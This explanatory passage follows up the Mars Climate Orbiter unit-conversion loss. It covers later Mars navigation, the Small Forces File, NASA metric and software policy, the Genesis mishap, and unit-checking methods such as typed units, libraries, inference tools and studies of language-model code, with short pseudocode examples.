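Mars Odyssey reached Mars on 24 October 2001 and passed over the north pole within a kilometre of its target height of 300 kilometres. Its navigators had faced the same problem as those of Mars Climate Orbiter. *2001 Mars Odyssey Orbit Determination During Interplanetary Cruise* (Antreasian, Baird and colleagues, 2005) names the desaturation firings as the largest source of error.

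To deal with the firings, the team spent the last two months of the flight holding Odyssey in an attitude where outside forces twisted it less, so the wheels would have built up spin more slowly. The navigators also compared the spacecraft's position with a quasar's, which measures sideways position directly.

JPL had been developing this kind of tracking since the late 1970s, long before the orbiter was lost. By 2013 it was accurate to about a billionth of a radian, which is about 200 metres at the distance of Mars in September 1999. The orbiter's arrival error of 169 kilometres was more than 800 times as large. Even a much less accurate version should have revealed an error of that size, if most of it lay across the line of sight.

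Odyssey's navigators also routinely compared solutions from many combinations of data. The 1999 navigators had already compared three kinds of solution and seen them disagree, but Odyssey's team had an independent measurement that could help show which solution was right.

The team made its last planned course correction 12 days before arrival. According to JPL's *Mars Odyssey Mission Status* (2001), the thrusters fired for three seconds and changed the velocity by 0.077 metres per second. Ignoring gravity, a sideways change of that size would move the arrival point by:

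0.077 metres per second × 1,030,000 seconds ≈ 79,000 metres

That is 79 kilometres from three seconds of thrust, about twice the shift that the orbiter's managers had considered and rejected in 1999.

In JPL's *Bob Mase, Mars Odyssey Navigator*, Odyssey's lead navigator recalled that the project also came under "intense scrutiny" after the losses and that his workload rose significantly. He said JPL had put its best navigators on the mission.

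Before Mars Science Laboratory delivered the Curiosity rover in 2012, its team had the decision rules that Mars Climate Orbiter lacked. The team drew a green box inside a larger yellow one to judge estimates of where the spacecraft was heading. According to *Mars Science Laboratory Orbit Determination*, if the estimate fell outside the green box but inside the yellow one, the team would make a fifth course correction only if the spacecraft was healthy. If the estimate fell outside the yellow box, the team would make the correction whatever the spacecraft's condition.

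### The thruster file today

JPL's navigators now get their thruster data from the Small Forces File, which serves the same purpose as the orbiter's desaturation file. JPL's Navigation and Ancillary Information Facility maintains the file's specification. The 2015 version, *Software Interface Specification Small Forces File*, covers eleven missions, from Mars Polar Lander to the asteroid mission OSIRIS-REx.

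The file gives the change in velocity from thruster firings rather than the impulse. The specification states a unit for each quantity that needs one, such as metres per second for velocity changes and seconds for durations. But the file itself does not include these units, even in its header, which gives the mission, spacecraft, producer and production time. A program reading the file must still assume, as the navigators did in 1999, that its producer followed the specification.

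The orbiter's specification also stated the units, so stating them would not have saved it. If a ground program repeated the old mistake for a one-second firing and then divided by the spacecraft's mass, it would write 0.00032 metres per second instead of 0.00143, and the file would look normal.

For Mars Odyssey, software on the ground decoded velocity changes that the spacecraft had already calculated and sent to Earth, according to the Planetary Data System's *Software Interface Specification for the Odyssey Small Forces Data File* (2003). The error on Mars Climate Orbiter had come from a ground program that calculated these changes separately, although the spacecraft's own calculation was correct. Odyssey's file also listed how many times each thruster had fired and for how long, in milliseconds. A navigator who knew the thrust and the spacecraft's mass could use those times to check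 the velocity figures.

JPL drafted the specification for the new file in June 1998, six months before the orbiter's launch, so the file could not have been a response to the loss. The drafts had gone through three reviews by November. The specification covered the lander but not the orbiter, although both belonged to the same project. The change history lists no revision of the file's units before December 2011, so the lander's file probably used metres per second from the start.

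That revision concerned GRAIL, a pair of spacecraft that mapped the Moon's gravity. Their reconstructed files give the push in kilogram-metres per second, equivalent to newton-seconds. The columns are still named for a change in velocity, so a note tells users to divide by the spacecraft's mass. The Navigation and Ancillary Information Facility's *Software Interface Specification Small Forces File* (2005) had no such exception. Anyone who missed the note would overstate the change in velocity of a 200-kilogram spacecraft by a factor of 200. It is odd for one column to hold two different quantities on an interface with this history, although an error that large would be much easier to notice than a factor of 4.45.

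Two organisations can also misunderstand each other about things other than units. In 2004 the group had to clarify that a positive change in mass meant a loss. According to Odyssey's specification, each thruster's timer restarts from zero after 65.535 seconds, so 70 seconds of firing would appear as about 4.5 seconds.

The specification for Odyssey also contained a mistake, unrelated to units. It listed the spacecraft's clock as counting seconds from day 000 of 1980, when the data actually counted from day 001, which is 1 January. Anyone who followed it literally would have dated everything a day early. A velocity change of 1 millimetre per second, misdated by a day, would shift the calculated position by 86 metres. Someone noticed that the document did not match the data, the kind of comparison that would also have exposed the Climate Orbiter's error. A colleague confirmed the right date,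 and the archive published a corrected text with a note explaining the change.

### NASA's rules on metric units and software

NASA had a metric policy long before it lost the orbiter. According to NASA's metric transition plan from the early 1990s, the policy dated to 1979, but "practical constraints" had limited the use of metric units.

NASA continued to use English units after the loss. In February 2001 its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found that most programmes used either English units or a mixture of English and metric units. *NASA IG recommends metric reforms* (2001), a news item on the website Spacetoday, gives the space shuttle as an example of a programme using English units and the International Space Station as an example of one using both. The inspector general recommended making metric the preferred system, with clear rules for exceptions.

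NASA's largest new programme of that decade asked for an exception to using metric units. Constellation, which was meant to return astronauts to the Moon, had planned to use metric but went back to mainly English units. In a programme directive published by SpaceRef, managers explained that changing to metric would cost far more than they could afford. The NASA Office of Inspector General concluded in 2010 that the request did not clearly meet the agency's criteria and paid too little attention to later projects, but it still expected NASA to approve the request. It also wanted NASA to stop granting blanket exceptions to large programmes when smaller projects within them could use metric, and it accepted the chief engineer's plans for dealing with this.

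In a comment on NASA Watch's *NASA Still Can't Get That Metric Stuff Right*, the site's editor, Keith Cowing, quoted a March 2010 policy that required all new space flight programmes to use metric units. Its successor (NASA, 2017) makes the agency's chief engineer responsible for the use of metric units, along with software and systems engineering. In April 2026 NASA's list of directives still included this policy, although its listed expiry date had passed ten months earlier.

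A stricter metric policy would have done little to protect Mars Climate Orbiter, because its specification already required metric units. The policy's main benefit is that engineers have fewer conversions to make, and so fewer chances to miss one. Constellation's managers were reasonable to argue that consistency mattered, because a project that used only pounds could also avoid most conversions.

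The software rules bear more directly on the two losses. NASA first issued its agency-wide software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, in 2004. The 2022 version requires projects to trace software requirements up to the system requirements they come from and down to the code and the tests. Such tracing should have exposed the sentence missing from Mars Polar Lander's software specification. The 2022 version also requires independent verification for NASA's largest projects, some medium-sized ones and any others that the head of safety selects. A small piece of ground software that nobody recognised as critical could still get little attention, and the rules help only if somebody enforces them, as Mars '98 had shown with risk management plans.

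### Three safe arrivals

Since 2000, NASA has put three more spacecraft into orbit around Mars. Mars Odyssey arrived in October 2001, Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter in March 2006 and MAVEN in September 2014. Lockheed Martin built all three and JPL navigated them, the same roles they had on Mars Climate Orbiter.

Three successes are encouraging but don't prove much. Before 2000, NASA sent six orbiters as far as Mars and lost two, Mars Observer and Mars Climate Orbiter. If the chance of success had stayed at two in three, the chance of three successes in a row would have been:

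2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 30 percent

So this record could fairly easily have happened without any improvement. There probably was an improvement, but the arrivals can't show which change caused it, because Odyssey had better tracking, an orientation that reduced the twist, more scrutiny and figures calculated on board all at once. NASA never flew a similar mission with only one of these changes.

The later orbiters also aimed higher. The table shows where two of them would have arrived with the same 169-kilometre error:

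| Spacecraft | Planned height | Height with the 1999 error |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 226 km | 57 km |
| Mars Odyssey | 300 km | 131 km |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | 491 km | 322 km |

Both later spacecraft would have survived the error that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter, if the 80-kilometre survival limit also applied to them. Their safe arrival therefore does not show that they were navigated well, although the measured accuracy of Odyssey's arrival shows that Odyssey was.

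The case for sideways tracking is based on how it works, not on the number of successes. But better measurements would have helped in 1999 only if someone had acted on them.

### Genesis and the upside-down sensors

Genesis, another JPL mission with a spacecraft built by Lockheed Martin, collected particles from the Sun and returned them to Earth in a capsule. On 8 September 2004 the capsule hit the Utah desert at 311 kilometres per hour after its parachutes failed to open. Scientists still expected to recover most of the results from the broken collectors.

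The capsule relied on small sensors called G-switches to detect when it was entering the atmosphere. Each contained a weight on a spring. As the air slowed the capsule, the weight was supposed to press against the spring and touch an electrical contact when the force reached three times that of gravity. When the force dropped below that level, the contact would break and start the timer for the parachutes.

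Lockheed Martin's designers had drawn the switches upside down, so the capsule's deceleration could not push the weights toward the contacts. The technicians installed the switches as drawn. The capsule had two electronics boxes in case one failed, each with a pair of switches, but the backup did not help because all the switches faced the wrong way.

NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* describes a history much like that of the small-forces program:

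| | Mars Climate Orbiter | Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | Ground program from Mars Global Surveyor | Capsule electronics from Stardust |
| What engineers changed | The thruster equation | The layout of the electronics box |
| What they lost | The conversion to newton-seconds | The correct direction of the switches |
| Check that missed the error | Hand calculation with the same error | Comparison of drawings, done incorrectly |
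| Test that could have found it | End-to-end test, apparently never done | Spinning the switches in a centrifuge, planned and then dropped |

The engineer who compared the drawings had trained in electronics and had little experience with complex mechanical ones. Nobody submitted the formal request required to change a verification method. Managers learned of the dropped centrifuge test from a single line in two presentations, which said that the check had moved to a "unit test" and that a "separate test" was unnecessary. They assumed the unit test would check the direction of the switches, but it checked only that the switches could complete a circuit. The board's chairman, Michael Ryschkewitsch, told NASA (2013) that people had been confused about "what the tests meant".

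A Red Team of outside reviewers examined the Genesis mission in June and October 2000, after both Mars inquiries had reported. JPL limited the June review to three days to avoid disrupting the schedule. In October, one group of reviewers recommended that somebody look into how the parachutes would be triggered, but nobody did, because no rule required follow-up on the Red Team's recommendations. As with Mars Polar Lander, adding experienced reviewers late in the project did not make up for a missing test.

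Genesis's budget, contract and division of work dated from the years of Faster, Better, Cheaper, and it launched in August 2001, too soon for the new software rules. It is therefore not a fair test of everything NASA changed, but it does show that publishing the lessons of 1999 was not enough to change a project already under way.

The Genesis board made twelve recommendations. It wanted NASA and JPL to assign their own engineers to follow a contractor's technical work, and to review inherited designs as thoroughly as new ones. It advised against relying on Red Teams and favoured review groups that would stay with a project throughout. It asked for more than extra training, because courses in writing requirements were already widely available and poor requirements were still common. The board also recorded that NASA had already begun requiring teams proposing missions like Genesis to include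 much larger financial reserves.

JPL's lead systems engineer on Genesis had agreed, with the project managers' approval, not to monitor or cross-check Lockheed Martin's systems engineering. The NASA report concluded that this made JPL's systems engineers "equally responsible" for the contractor's mistakes. By contrast, the Mishap Board of 1999 had not listed JPL's thin supervision among the causes of the orbiter's loss.

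## Checking units by machine

Computer scientists were proposing unit checks for programming languages by 1978, about twenty years before Lockheed Martin's programmers adapted the small-forces program. The simplest kind of check would not have helped them, because it compares only dimensions.

Physicists build dimensions from mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Force has the dimension MLT⁻², and multiplying it by time gives impulse:

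MLT⁻² × T = MLT⁻¹

Newton-seconds and pound-seconds have the same dimensions, so a program that checks only dimensions would accept one in place of the other. To catch the orbiter's error, a program has to record each quantity's unit or convert every quantity to a common unit on input.

Some modern tools have the same limitation. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a fault in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source program for flying drones. The program calculated how close the drone would come to an obstacle by subtracting a distance in metres from one in centimetres, so it could fail to detect that the drone would pass too close. A checker called Phys could not detect the mixed units because it treated both numbers simply as lengths.

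### Units as types

Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and text, and reject operations that make no sense for a type. In most languages a measurement is just a number. *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997) describes a language in which a number's type includes its unit. A program can add or compare two numbers only if their units match. When it multiplies or divides numbers, it also multiplies or divides their units. A function can be written to work with any unit. For example, a function that squares a number returns a result in the square of that number's unit.

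Kennedy considered whether types should carry dimensions or units. He concluded that units were the sensible choice if a language allowed several units with the same dimension, as in the orbiter's case.

He also proved that programs in this language do not depend on the choice of units. If a user switches from kilograms to pounds, every input grows by a factor of about 2.2, and a function that returns a squared mass must give an answer 2.2² times as large. The proof works only because the language has no built-in way to convert one unit to another, since a conversion depends on the sizes of the units.

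*A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) adds conversions to a small language of this kind and proves how much of Kennedy's result still holds. Programs still behave consistently if all units of one dimension change by the same factor. Adding metres to feet is an error unless the programmer asks for a conversion.

Allen's system also checks conversion factors for contradictions. Suppose a programmer declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres. The first two declarations make a yard 0.9144 metres, which contradicts the third, so the system rejects them. It cannot reject a single wrong factor that contradicts no other declaration, but for many programs it can report whether such a mistake would change the answer.

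Kennedy's work reached professional programmers in 2008, when Microsoft added units to its language F#. In Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*, Kennedy calculates how fast he would hit the ground if he jumped out of his window. The compiler, the program that checks and translates the code, determines that the answer is in metres per second. When he tries to add a height to an acceleration, the compiler reports an error. A conversion factor in F# is a number with a unit, such as 4.45 newtons per pound-force, so a programmer can see what it is for.

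The compiler removes the units once it has checked them. This keeps the finished program fast but leaves it with no units to write into a file.

### Libraries for C++ and Python

Programmers who do not want to change languages can use a library, a package of ready-made code. In C++, a library called Boost.Units wraps each number in a type that includes its unit, and the compiler checks the units before the program runs. In Python, libraries such as Pint and Astropy's units module store the unit with the number and check it as the program runs. They convert between compatible units automatically, so adding a foot to a metre gives 1.3048 metres.

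Automatic conversion is convenient and would have suited the small-forces program. But Allen prefers to make programmers request each conversion, partly because this helps them control rounding errors.

*Quantities and units library* (Pusz, Berner and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding units to the C++ standard library, which comes with every compiler. Two study groups of the C++ standards committee reviewed the idea for more than three years, according to the *Report from the Croydon 2026 ISO C++ Committee meeting* (2026). The committee finished the 2026 edition of the language in March without including the proposal.

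In June 2026 the committee's numerics group voted eight to three, with one member neutral, to send the proposal to the group that decides the library's design. That group was due to discuss it in Brazil in November. Mateusz Pusz, who presented the proposal, wrote in the *Report from the Brno 2026 ISO C++ Committee meeting* (2026) that the target was still C++29, the next edition, and that much work remained.

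Pusz also wants the library to distinguish between total amounts, differences and points on a scale, as with temperatures. One committee member objected that three kinds of quantity, each with its own rules, would be a lot to learn. Members of the committee's education group were more enthusiastic and named Mars Climate Orbiter as a good example for motivating students.

### Programs that work out units for themselves

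Type systems and libraries require programmers to label the units in their code. A third approach uses another program to infer the units in existing code.

*Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes Phriky-Units, a tool that checks units in robot programs. Many of these programs share libraries that define quantities such as speed and force. The researchers spent three or four days listing the units of 246 of these quantities. The tool follows the quantities through a program and reports places where the program adds or compares quantities with different units, or stores them in the same variable.

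The researchers ran the tool on 213 open-source robot systems, about 934,000 lines of code, and found unit inconsistencies in 11 percent of the systems. They then checked every report by hand. Of the 46 high-confidence reports, 40 were correct and 6 were false alarms. The low-confidence reports were much less accurate, with 64 correct and 107 false. Nobody knew how many errors the programs contained, so the researchers could not work out what share the tool had missed.

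One of the errors Phriky-Units found was in the software of a robot called Romeo, which added metres to square metres when calculating a distance. The developers fixed the error as soon as the researchers asked about it. But Phriky-Units, like Phys, checks only dimensions, so it would have accepted the orbiter's pound-seconds.

Its false alarms also show why the small-forces program would have been hard to analyse. In one typical case, the code contained the constant 10000, whose implied unit the tool could not infer. The conversion that the orbiter's programmers removed was also hidden in a constant.

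SA4U, the tool Taylor and colleagues built for drone software, tracks units by recording each one's size as a power of ten relative to the standard metric unit, so a centimetre is −2 relative to a metre. On this scale, a pound-force is about 0.65 relative to a newton, and a program that mixed the two would fail the check.

The tool gets its units from two places. It runs the drone's software in a simulator and compares the program's variables with simulated quantities whose units are known. It also reads the definition files for MAVLink, a standard set of messages between drones and their control stations. These files, roughly a machine-readable counterpart to the orbiter's interface specification, give the unit of each field.

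Taylor and colleagues tested SA4U on ArduPilot and PX4, another drone program. SA4U found five of six known errors and 14 that nobody had reported. Two of the 14 were mix-ups of units with the same dimension, like the orbiter's error. In one, the code failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. To measure false alarms, the researchers examined the 32 reports for five randomly chosen files and found that 12, or about 38 percent, were wrong. These samples are small, and the known errors came from versions of the software that the researchers could still build.

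Most of the new errors involved more than one part of a program. The researchers thought that programmers could easily remember the units within a single procedure, and that simple tests would expose mistakes there. They thought programmers were more likely to misunderstand a procedure somebody else wrote, or to miss a change in the MAVLink specification.

### Code from language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write a lot of scientific code, and they make unit errors too. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) asked eight models to write scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the movement of atoms. Each model wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks. The hardest task was to simulate a piece of metal hitting a target at 2 kilometres per second.

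LAMMPS takes speeds in ångströms per picosecond, and 1 ångström per picosecond is 100 metres per second, so the right number for 2 kilometres per second was 20. The models often wrote 2000, which would make the projectile travel at 200 kilometres per second. Only one of the 80 scripts for this task was fully correct, though many also had other faults.

The researchers then gave two models a tool that checked a script's grammar and ran its first few steps. Five of the six resulting scripts were correct. In the sixth, the model had multiplied by the spacing of the crystal once too often, which made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in each direction. The script still passed the automatic checks, and a human expert had to find the mistake. (The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.)

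Language models can also help to find unit errors. *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026), from the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool that uses a model to label the quantities in a program and then looks for labels that do not match. The company tested the tool on errors from its earlier, unpublished audits. The tool found 93 percent of them on average, while a model simply asked to look for such errors found 50 percent. The result suggests that models are more reliable at labelling quantities than at spotting the errors directly. But the company did not publish a false-alarm rate or the number of errors in the test, so the tool is hard to compare with the others.

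### The orbiter's file, written three ways

A simplified version of the orbiter's interface shows what these methods could have done. In each version, a thruster fires for one second with a force of 0.202 pounds, or 0.9 newtons. The first version uses bare numbers:

```
# Lockheed Martin's small-forces program
impulse = 0.202 * 1
write(file, impulse)              # writes 0.202

# JPL's navigation software
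impulse = read_number(file)       # 0.202, used as newton-seconds
delta_v = impulse / mass
```

Neither program contains anything that a computer could recognise as a mistake. The second version gives the numbers unit types:

```
# Lockheed Martin's small-forces program
impulse = 0.202 lbf * 1 s         # type: lbf·s
save(impulse)                     # error: save accepts only N·s
save(convert(impulse, N·s))       # accepted, writes 0.9

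# JPL's navigation software
impulse = read_number(file) as N·s
```

The compiler now catches a forgotten conversion, but only because somebody copied the requirement for newton-seconds from the interface specification into the "save" function. If that function accepted pound-seconds, the small-forces program's units would be consistent and it would write 0.202.

The navigation software could not detect this, because a plain text file contains only the characters "0.202" and the last line of the example attaches newton-seconds to whatever number it reads. Each organisation's program would pass its own unit check, and the navigators would still get the wrong impulse. Unit types work only within a program, and the orbiter's data passed from one organisation's program to another's.

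Unit types also catch errors only if the labels are correct. The old equation had the conversion built in, so a programmer using unit types might have labelled its main constant as newtons. A later programmer could have replaced the number with the new thruster's figure in pounds without changing the label, and the compiler would have accepted it.

Kennedy wrote in 2008 that unit annotations and automatic checks would "in all likelihood" have prevented the loss. That claim seems a little too confident. Unit types would probably have helped, because a programmer who has to write a unit next to a number has a reason to look up the unit, and the manufacturer's equations were in English units. But unit types would have protected the navigators only if the programmers had labelled the new figure correctly and the code that wrote the file had enforced the specification.

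In the third version, the file declares its unit and the receiving program checks it:

```
# Lockheed Martin's small-forces program
write(file, number(impulse), unit(impulse))    # writes 0.202 lbf·s

# JPL's navigation software
value, unit = read(file)
if unit is missing or unit is not N·s:
    stop and report the unit
```

This would have caught the error the first time JPL's software successfully read a file. The program could instead convert the value to 0.9 newton-seconds and continue. That might be useful during a flight, but before launch it would be better to stop, because the file's producer may have ignored other parts of the specification too.

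The unit in the file has to come from the value itself. If the programmer types "N·s", the unit the specification requires, into the header by hand, the header will still read "N·s" when the numbers are in pound-seconds. A wrong label would be worse than no label, since it would give the navigators a reason to trust the file.

### Comparing two answers

Another check would have worked without any unit labels. The spacecraft calculated its own velocity changes correctly and sent them to Earth, so a short program could have compared them with the figures from the ground:

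```
for each firing:
    ratio = spacecraft_delta_v / ground_delta_v

if the ratios are nearly constant and not close to 1:
    report the typical ratio
    list any unit conversions that match it
```

With perfect data, every ratio would be 4.45. The program could compare the ratio with a short list of common conversion factors, such as 2.2 for pounds in a kilogram, 3.28 for feet in a metre and 4.45 for newtons in a pound-force.

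Real data are messier. If both figures for the one-second firing were rounded to the nearest tenth of a millimetre per second, they would be 1.4 and 0.3, which gives a ratio of 4.67. Longer firings and larger samples reduce this problem. Suppose the individual ratios vary randomly by about 10 percent. The average of 25 firings would then typically be accurate to:

10 percent ÷ √25 = 2 percent

With 25 firings, the ratio would be about 4.45, give or take 0.09. That is too far from 1 to dismiss, and close enough to the number of newtons in a pound-force, 4.448, to investigate. The thrusters fired so often that the navigators would not have waited long for 25 firings.

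SA4U uses a similar idea to infer units. If a variable in the drone's software is always about the same multiple of a known quantity in the simulator, the tool infers that the two differ only in their units. For example, a variable that is always 100 times the drone's height in metres is probably the height in centimetres.

The comparison would still miss an error in the thruster model that both calculations used. The table shows how the four approaches would handle three different mistakes, assuming that the "save" function in the typed version accepts only newton-seconds.

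| Mistake | Bare numbers | Unit types | File with a declared unit | Comparison with the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer labels the thrust in pounds but forgets to convert | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Programmer labels a figure in pounds as newtons | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Manufacturer's thrust figure is wrong in both calculations | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

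The comparison also requires two separate calculations. On Mars Odyssey, the ground software only decoded the spacecraft's figures, so the comparison would have revealed only decoding mistakes.

### Why few projects use these tools

Unit checking has been available for decades, but few programmers use it. Of the 213 robot systems that Ore and colleagues examined, three used Boost.Units and none used a language with built-in units. Taylor and colleagues found no unit libraries in popular open-source drone software.

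The main reason is probably the work of labelling variables with their units. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020), a summary of research on scientific programs in Fortran, reports that programs of 10,000 lines had about 1,000 variables. In a set of small programs, a tool that inferred units from a few labels reduced the work by about 80 percent. ArduPilot already works and has almost 850,000 lines. If it had variables at the same rate, programmers would have to label about 85,000 of them, or 17,000 with the tool's help.

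Old code is a particular problem for spacecraft because projects inherit so much of it. The people who wrote it may have left, and the comments may not give the units. Someone who guesses the units wrong will add a false label to a program that was working correctly. Language models could make labelling much less work, but people would still have to check the labels, and Trail of Bits warns that its tool will always make some errors.

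False alarms also waste engineers' time. An engineer who investigates 32 reports and finds that 12 are wrong may still think the work worthwhile. But many would stop reading the low-confidence reports from Phriky-Units, almost two in three of which were wrong.

A conversion can be wrong even when the units are labeled correctly. Allen mentions a unit checker that found such an error in a widely used weather model. An equation for converting grams to micrograms multiplied by 0.000001 instead of a million, so the result was too small by a factor of a trillion.

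These drawbacks are a good reason not to label every variable in an old program, but a weak one for omitting units from a file that passes between organisations. The desaturation file had far fewer quantities to label than the programs that wrote and read it. JPL could have kept its 20-year-old trajectory code unchanged and added a small program to check the units of each incoming file before the code read it.
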